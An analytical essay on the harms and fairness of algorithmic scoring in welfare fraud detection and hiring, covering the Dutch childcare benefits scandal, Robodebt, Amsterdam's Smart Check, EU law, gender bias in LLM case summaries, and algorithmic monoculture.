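One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, but not by enough to get a claim flagged on its own. The regulator found records of this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority says it had used it since 2013. The model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, even if they had a second nationality, contrary to many accounts. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, but none of the indicators measured that. The regulator concluded that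 the office could have used less intrusive data and that the indicator was discriminatory. The office removed the indicator only because it no longer improved the predictions.

Staff also used nationality outside the model. A team set up in 2013 to fight organised fraud mostly investigated childcare providers, and sometimes the parents who used them. Benefits staff counted applications by nationality to look for unusual increases, and in two cases they requested data on every applicant of a particular nationality. The regulator found this discriminatory too. It could not determine how often staff ran the counts, because an employee had deleted the queries, citing privacy rules.

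The regulator had begun asking questions after a tip-off in April 2017. That July, the tax authority replied that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Almost two years later, the head of the benefits office admitted that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete. The regulator later fined the authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

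### From a small mistake to a large debt

The consequences of a check did far more damage than the check itself. In an invented example, a year of childcare costs €13,000, of which the benefit covers €12,000. The parent has to pay the other €1,000 but can prove paying only €800. For years the office interpreted the law to mean that this parent was entitled to nothing and had to repay the full €12,000. Low-income families get the most benefit, so they faced the largest demands. Officials also decided that some parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused them an affordable repayment plan.

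Appeals seldom helped parents, because the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation, which left lower courts little room to decide otherwise. In October 2019 the Council ruled that the office could instead reduce a benefit in proportion to the mistake.

The National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the office's approach was disproportionately harsh, and a government advisory committee later concluded that the office had deliberately gone beyond the limits of enforcement. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its findings. *Unprecedented Injustice* criticised officials, ministers, the parliament that had passed the strict laws, and the judges who had upheld them.

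By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). The average award was about €40,400. About 61% of victims received the minimum of €30,000, and 4% received more than €90,000.

The number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, called this incorrect and incomplete. She said the records show only that the office sent parents a letter, not whether or how they replied. If NRC is right, there are at most about 24,000 victims.

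Money does not compensate for all of the harm. More than 2,000 children from affected families went into care, according to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026), though a child can go into care for several reasons at once. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, according to Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti's parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

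### Separating the score from the rules

The table traces each kind of harm to its source.

| Harm | Main source |
|---|---|
| Extra checks on people without Dutch nationality | The risk model, and staff hunting for organised fraud |
| Delayed payments during a check | The office's procedure, triggered by a high score |
| Benefits stopped without an individual assessment | Officials |
| Repayment of a whole year's benefit over a small mistake | The law, as the office and the courts interpreted it |
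| No affordable repayment plan | Officials' finding of intent or gross negligence |
| Failed appeals | The courts |

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) treats the model as central to the scandal and argues that racial profiling was part of its design. The regulator's findings on nationality support much of that criticism, but they don't show that the model produced most of the victims. If officials checked 100 flagged claims a month from 2013 to 2019, they checked about 8,400. Even if every check had led to an injustice, that would account for about a fifth of the recognised victims, or a third if NRC is right. The true number of checks may have been higher, since the office described a different rule. But the compensation scheme also covers benefits going back to 2005, eight years before the model existed.

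The ministry's own test for unfair treatment also concerns what officials did. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists five signs of bias against an individual parent, none of which requires a risk score: officials stopped the benefit without looking at the case, asked for far too many documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for missing information, or refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

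The model mainly affected which families suffered, while the repayment rules mainly affected how much they suffered. If the office had picked claims at random, the same rules would have ruined different families, fewer of them foreign. If it had kept the model but asked parents to repay only what they could not account for, a flag would usually have led to some paperwork and a late payment.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme did similar damage without predicting anyone's behaviour. From 2015 it took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and correctly reported no income, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment. This averaging would have been just as wrong if clerks had done it by hand.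 The government demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. It raised at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

### Why most flags can fall on honest people

In the earlier example of a city benefit, most flags were false alarms because only 2% of households had been overpaid. Suppose fraud is rarer still, and 100 of 10,000 claimants (1%) commit it. A model flags 80% of the fraudsters and 5% of the honest claimants. It flags 80 fraudsters and 495 honest claimants (5% of 9,900), so 86% of the people flagged are honest.

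The model is useful, since the office would expect to find only about six fraudsters if it checked 575 people at random. But an official who treats a flag as proof will be wrong six times out of seven. For honest people to be a minority of those flagged, the model would have to flag fewer than 80 of the 9,900 honest people, an error rate below about 0.8%, without missing more fraud.

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. The table shows results for the same model, with the same error rates, in three groups of 10,000 claimants.

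| Share who commit fraud | Guilty people flagged | Honest people flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| 7% | 560 | 465 | 45% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 6% |

An office that tests its model only on past investigations can be misled, because wrongdoing is far more common in those files than in ordinary claims. A model that looks almost perfect on the files, as in the bottom row, could be wrong about nearly half of the people it flags in ordinary use. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. Asking 495 honest people for a payslip would inconvenience them, but stopping their benefits could make some of them lose their homes.

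### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The city of Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model for screening new applications for social assistance. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on the model's code, which the journalists obtained, and on tests they had the city run on its confidential data. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems with a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers.

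Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnicity. Unlike officials at the tax authority, staff could find out what had raised a score, because the city chose a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. According to the City of Amsterdam, an employee checked each application that the model selected. The city also brought in academics and consultants and asked a council of welfare recipients for its views. Lighthouse Reports notes that the welfare recipients' council sharply criticised the project, but the city went ahead.

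To test for bias, the city first had to decide what counted as fair. The table shows four possible measures of fairness for the original model. "Wrongly flagged" means the model flagged someone whose application did not need further investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
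| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with Wisconsin's dropout scores, the direction of the bias depends on the measure. The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. The percentages imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications needed investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. That difference may partly reflect bias, because it is based on judgments by city staff that the city admitted were open to interpretation.

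The city chose the second measure, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. When groups differ in how often they need investigating, an imperfect model cannot have the same three error rates for every group: the share of people flagged among those who need no investigation, the share missed among those who do, and the share of flags that are wrong. Lighthouse Reports describes this more broadly, as a trade-off in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another, but a more accurate model could still improve all three rates.

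In its first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

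The city then retrained the model with different weights on the past cases. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to others among the cases judged worth investigating, and did the reverse among the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between a foreign background and a need for investigation, and the gap in wrong flags almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct other biases, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

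From June to August 2023 the city used the retrained model on all new applications, now with real investigations. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also failed at its main task, because investigations increased while the share that found a problem barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

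The model flagged too many people because cases that needed investigating were overrepresented in its training data. They made up more than half of that data, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit recipients. A higher threshold might have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Three months of applications may have produced too few wrong flags in each group for a reliable comparison, or the applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data.

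### Did Amsterdam fail?

Guo and Geiger (2025) ask in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* whether such programs can ever be fair. Amsterdam's experience gives good reasons to doubt it. The city had time, money, expert advice and a sincere wish to avoid discrimination, yet each correction left or created a bias elsewhere. It corrected for nationality because it had thought to measure it, but it could not correct for every group at once. It also had to train the model on decisions by the caseworkers it hoped to improve on.

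The same events can also count as a success for the safeguards. Amsterdam tested its model for bias before and after it went live, and stopped using it after three months. The tax authority, by contrast, used its nationality indicator for at least two and a half years and gave the regulator false information about it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Their models may have been more biased than Amsterdam's, but without such tests neither organisation could tell.

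The second reading fits the record better as an account of how to limit harm, but it does not support the idea that a little more work would have produced a fair model. The city did not need to settle whether it would have, because a model that finds no more problems than caseworkers do is not worth using even if it treats every group alike. Shelving the model did not make the process fair either. Applicants went back to caseworkers whose earlier decisions had shown a bias against women, and who had not been tested so closely until the city wanted to replace part of their work.

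### What the law requires

Dutch judges had already stopped one fraud scoring system, SyRI, which allowed public bodies to combine records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing, and pick out people to investigate. The authorities had used it in a few poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the model secret, so people could not find out how it had scored them and the court could not check it for discrimination. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but objected to its use on this scale with so little transparency.

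The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where a law permits the decision and provides safeguards. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a woman a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Until then, organisations could argue that the rule did not apply to a score that someone else acted on.

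A benefits office therefore cannot escape the rule just by having an official click "approve". The rule may not have covered the Dutch childcare model, because officials examined the flagged claims and a court might not regard a request for documents as a significant effect. A parent whose payments stopped for months because of a high score would have a stronger case. In February 2025 the same court added that people subject to an automated decision are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. Staff at the Dutch benefits office could not have given one, because they did not know how the model used parents' data.

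The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The developer has to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The authority has to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, assign competent staff to supervise it and tell the people concerned that it is being used. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare for a human decision, but not if they profile individuals, as fraud scores do. An authority might still argue that choosing which claims to check is different from assessing entitlement.

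These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for benefits, employment and education, among other uses, is 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The amendment also gives organisations a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An office needs to know people's nationality to compare how a model treats different nationalities. Amsterdam needed this kind of data to discover that its model was biased, although the tax authority had broken the law by using such data to choose whom to check.

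Even after 2027, the AI Act would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The GDPR has no such exclusion. The Act also will not settle whether fraud scoring is worth the risk. In May 2026, a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the danger of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

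### Language models in casework

Public bodies have also begun to use language models for the paperwork involved in decisions. In England, dozens of local councils have given social workers tools that transcribe conversations with people who need care and draft the notes. The tools do not score anyone, but a council decides how much help someone gets partly by reading a description of their needs.

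In 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested whether language models describe men and women differently. He took the case notes of 617 older people receiving care from a London council, made a second version of each with the sex reversed, and had models summarise both. This produced almost 30,000 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly than women's, and more often used words such as "disabled" and "complex" for men. It was more likely to play down women's needs or leave them out. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

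If a council used a model like Gemma, a woman could get less care than a man with identical needs, even though the software only writes summaries and makes no decisions. Rickman measured the wording of the summaries, not the care people received. A social worker who knows the person might notice what is missing, but a manager who approves budgets from the summary alone would not. Rickman also tested the models directly rather than the products councils buy, whose makers do not always disclose which model they use. A council could run the same test on its own software by reversing the sex in a few hundred old case notes, which would cost far less than what Amsterdam attempted.

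## The argument that AI in institutions will spread these effects

The experiments on feeds mostly found small effects, but some legal scholars fear that similar systems will do more damage inside institutions, whose decisions people cannot easily avoid. They argue that prediction, sorting and feedback loops will spread from feeds to jobs, benefits, courts and schools, and that the people who run those institutions will gradually lose the ability to notice and correct the harm.

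Yeung's *Five fears about mass predictive personalisation in an age of surveillance capitalism* (2018) set out an early version of this argument, mainly about shops and online services. Yeung feared that firms would use profiles to exploit customers, manipulate them and shut out those who brought in little money, and that this would entrench inequality over time. Firms might also rely on the same lasting facts about a person, such as income and neighbourhood, so that one seller after another made them poor offers.

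Yeung's last fear was about community. Anyone can walk into an expensive supermarket and pay what its regulars pay, but online each customer sees only their own version of the shop. People who cannot compare their treatment cannot easily object to it together, and people who get used to services built around their own tastes may care less about equality. Yeung conceded that nobody could prove personalised media had made politics more polarised, though she found it plausible. Experiments have since tested part of that claim and found effects close to zero. The studies of job adverts give stronger support to her fear about exclusion.

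Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, extend this concern to courts, universities, the press and government. They argue that staff who hand their work to AI lose expertise, that software hides rules people would otherwise question, and that people who deal with machines have less contact with each other. They think this happens even when AI works as designed, and call it a "death sentence for civic institutions".

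The full argument depends on several claims, some much better supported than others:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People who make the final decision often follow the software | Observed in experiments |
| Employers that use one vendor's models tend to reject the same people | Observed at one vendor |
| Sharing a more accurate model can make decisions worse overall | Modelled |
| A score can cause the outcome it predicts | Mostly modelled |
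| Staff who rely on AI lose their skills | Early evidence, largely from workers' own reports |
| Institutions stop adapting, lose public trust and fail | Forecast |

### Ten employers and one model

The second and third claims concern algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and 1,000 people apply to all ten. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about one of the 1,000 is rejected everywhere. If the employers share one model and one cut-off, they all reject the same 500 people. Each employer still rejects half of its applicants, so none would see anything unusual in its own figures.

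The example counts rejections at the screening stage, not lost jobs. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that sharing a model does not change the number of vacancies. If the ten employers have ten vacancies each and fill them all, 900 of the 1,000 applicants miss out whether or not the employers share a model, though sharing one changes which 900. Someone who narrowly loses one job may also be the top remaining candidate for the next.

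That answers the objection for a single round of hiring, as long as employers don't leave vacancies open while they chase the same few candidates. The answer is less convincing if the same people lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent model would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that a varied set of models could also keep rejecting the same people. Whether they are right about a given model depends on what it measures and how often.

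They reach a similar conclusion about discrimination. If every available model ranked one group or another last, a shared model would certainly exclude a whole group, while with many models some of that group's members might be accepted. If no model is that biased, a shared model cannot exclude a whole group, but several different models together still might.

### How a better model can lead to worse hiring

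Monoculture can also harm employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person. Each can rely on its own recruiter or on an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and the second takes the best remaining person on its list.

In an invented example, one candidate is excellent and two are ordinary. The algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 70% of the time, and each recruiter does so 60% of the time. When either ranks her lower, second and third place are equally likely.

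- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on one list. They miss the excellent candidate only when she comes last, so one of them hires her 85% of the time.
- If both use recruiters, the first firm hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second recruiter prefers her to the remaining ordinary candidate 70% of the time. (This is the 60% in which he ranks her first, plus half of the 20% in which he ranks her second, because the person above her has already gone.) One of the firms therefore hires her 60% + (40% × 70%) = 88% of the time.

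The firms would choose the algorithm anyway. When both use it, each has a 42.5% chance of getting the excellent candidate, and if one firm switched back to its recruiter, its chance would fall to 40.5%. Each firm's choice is therefore sensible, but together they hire worse people than if both had used recruiters, because a second recruiter adds a new opinion and a second use of the same ranking does not. In the example, sharing the algorithm would beat using two recruiters only if it ranked the excellent candidate first more than 76% of the time.

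Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that produces this result, however good the recruiters are. The loss may be small. In one of their examples, the hires are worth about 4% less in total, and in one standard model of ranking, sharing a list makes no difference.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put an upper limit on the damage in a more general model with any number of firms. If rankings are more often right than wrong about any two candidates, firms that choose for themselves get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, though the loss could still be serious.

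Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom co-wrote the 2021 paper, think this loss of information is a stronger objection to monoculture than exclusion is. One remedy is to average the scores of several different models into one shared score, which keeps the variety of assessments, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

### Shared rejection in real hiring

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured shared rejection in software that employers were using. They had records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of random players. It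 then recommended applicants whose results looked more like the employees', and the rest were unlikely to get any further.

The models rejected about 42% of applications. If those decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. Among people who applied for ten jobs, about 1 in 6,000 would have been rejected from all ten, but 4% were. People who apply for ten jobs may choose more selective ones, but rejection from every job was still more common than chance would predict when the researchers used each job's own rejection rate.

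In some cases the companies were using the same model, since 42 of the models served more than one company. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. An applicant who played badly one afternoon could have that result count in every application for most of a year. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a decent model responds to changes in a person, but that gave this applicant little protection while the models were scoring old results.

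Applying for a wider range of jobs would have made total rejection less likely. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models and found that even the least successful would have been recommended by 52 of them. But when the researchers limited people to jobs that similar applicants had tried for, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent. Most people in the data had applied for only one pymetrics job, so few faced repeated rejection by its models.

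Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated hiring by 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, because the models tended to agree. The simulation did not account for who was suited to the job.

It is less clear how much human recruiters agree. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment with invented job applications. Rejections followed almost exactly the pattern that independent decisions would produce, which suggests that shared rejection is peculiar to algorithms. However, Kline and colleagues had deliberately made the CVs equally appealing, so recruiters had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in experience and qualifications, and ten recruiters might well all reject the same weak one.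 A fair test would give the same varied set of CVs to recruiters and to models.

Neither dataset shows who would have done the job well. Some people rejected for all ten jobs they applied for may have been poor candidates for every one, so the 4% measures shared rejection rather than shared error.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, which computer scientists call performative prediction. Suppose a lender charges people more interest if its model predicts that they will default, and the higher payments push some of them into default. For one group of borrowers, the result is:

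actual risk = 6% + (0.4 × predicted risk)

If the model starts by predicting 20%, then 14% of the group default. The lender retrains the model on these results, it predicts 14%, and 11.6% default. After more rounds, the prediction and the outcome both settle at 10%. An audit that compared the two would then show no error, even though four of those ten percentage points come from the lender's own charges. To detect the effect, the lender would have to offer the ordinary rate to some randomly chosen borrowers.

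This goes further than the feedback loop in which a benefits office finds errors only in the files it opens. The office's records are misleading, whereas the lender's are correct and the defaults really happened. Hartzog and Silbey draw on work by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object that predictive AI does not account for the effects of its own decisions.

Monoculture could make the problem worse. Someone wrongly rejected by one employer may be hired by the next, with little effect on their career. But if many employers use the same score, that person may be out of work for a year, and the next model may give them a lower score because of the gap. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on the damage that long-term unemployment does to people's health and finances, but they did not follow the applicants in their own data to see whether this happened.

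A score can also make its own prediction false, as when a flagged pupil gets help and graduates. The Wisconsin evaluation tested for both effects at once, at least for pupils near the cut-off. If a high-risk label had led teachers to give up on pupils, it should have lowered their graduation rate, but its estimated effect was slightly positive.

### Expertise, judgement and trust

Hartzog and Silbey's broader claims have less evidence. For their claim about expertise, they cite a 2025 survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, but less effort does not prove a loss of skill. The trial in Turkey, where pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam, is stronger evidence, but it tested learners rather than experienced staff. Employers could test for a loss of skill by having some staff work without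 AI for a few months and then giving everyone the same cases.

Hartzog and Silbey's example for decision-making is software that decides which medical bills an insurer will pay. The patient finds out that the cost has gone up but not which rule caused it, so cannot argue that the rule is unfair. They also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 by not reporting an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a false alarm. They argue that AI has nothing at stake and no reason to challenge a decision. One answer is to keep a person between the software and the decision, as Petrov was, and many institutions do this. But in the hiring experiment, people often followed even severely biased recommendations, and this deference is the best-supported part of Hartzog and Silbey's argument.

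The paper's evidence that AI isolates people is thin. It cites a study of people who had received poor AI-generated work from colleagues. Half of them came to see the colleague as less capable, and 42% as less trustworthy. That could harm working relationships, but it is far less than the loss of solidarity the paper predicts.

They also cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case in which AI caused 30,000 parents to be falsely accused of fraud. Officials, harsh laws and the courts did more of the damage than the risk score did, so the scandal is weak evidence about how much harm AI adds.

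*AI in Everyday Life* (2026) argues that even an accurate system that explains its decisions can damage trust, because people also want someone to listen to their side. The article uses composite stories based on published accounts, so it cannot show how often this happens. It also cites research in which people considered automated decisions more impartial than human ones.

### Compared with what?

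Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In an abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that they compare AI with institutions as they ought to be rather than as they are. In one of his examples, cited in Paul Horwitz's Jotwell review of both papers, someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect legal help from AI and no help at all.

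The objection is strong in several of the cases here. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and recruiters at large companies called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names. The objection is weaker against a claim about the future, because an office might make better decisions with AI this year and still find in ten years that none of its staff can do the work without it.

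Horwitz thinks respect for institutions was falling well before AI, which he likens to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. He sees the two papers as applying different standards, with Perlman weighing harms against benefits and Hartzog and Silbey treating the danger as so catastrophic and irreversible that waiting for proof would be reckless. But precaution would leave some people without help, and Hartzog and Silbey do not estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

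There is also evidence that statistical rules can beat human judgement. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared the two, mostly in medicine and psychology. Rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in at most 16% of the studies. One likely reason is that a rule treats identical cases the same way, while a person's judgement varies with mood, tiredness and the last case they saw.

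But a consistent rule also repeats its mistakes. A study of one decision-maker at a time can show that a rule is more accurate than a person, but Kleinberg and Raghavan's result means such a study cannot show whether every employer should adopt the same rule. Not every model is better than the people it is meant to replace, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check. The trial of AI interviews in the Philippines is more encouraging, although human recruiters still decided whom to hire.

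A model is at least easier to examine than thousands of officials. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture could make discrimination easier to detect, because one ranking determines the results. Bommasani and colleagues could check how people would have fared in jobs they had never applied for, which would be nearly impossible with human recruiters. They also found a bias that pymetrics' own researchers had missed. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. That is an impact ratio of 0.90, and American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each job separately, 10.6% of those with enough data fell significantly below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those jobs received more than a quarter of all Black applicants' applications.

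Such tests need access to the data. Pymetrics gave the researchers access and could not veto their findings, whereas Workday has so far kept its bias-testing data from the people suing it. Bias is also harder to correct than to detect. Pymetrics had already tried to remove bias from each of its models, and Amsterdam's retraining of Smart Check reversed a bias instead of removing it.
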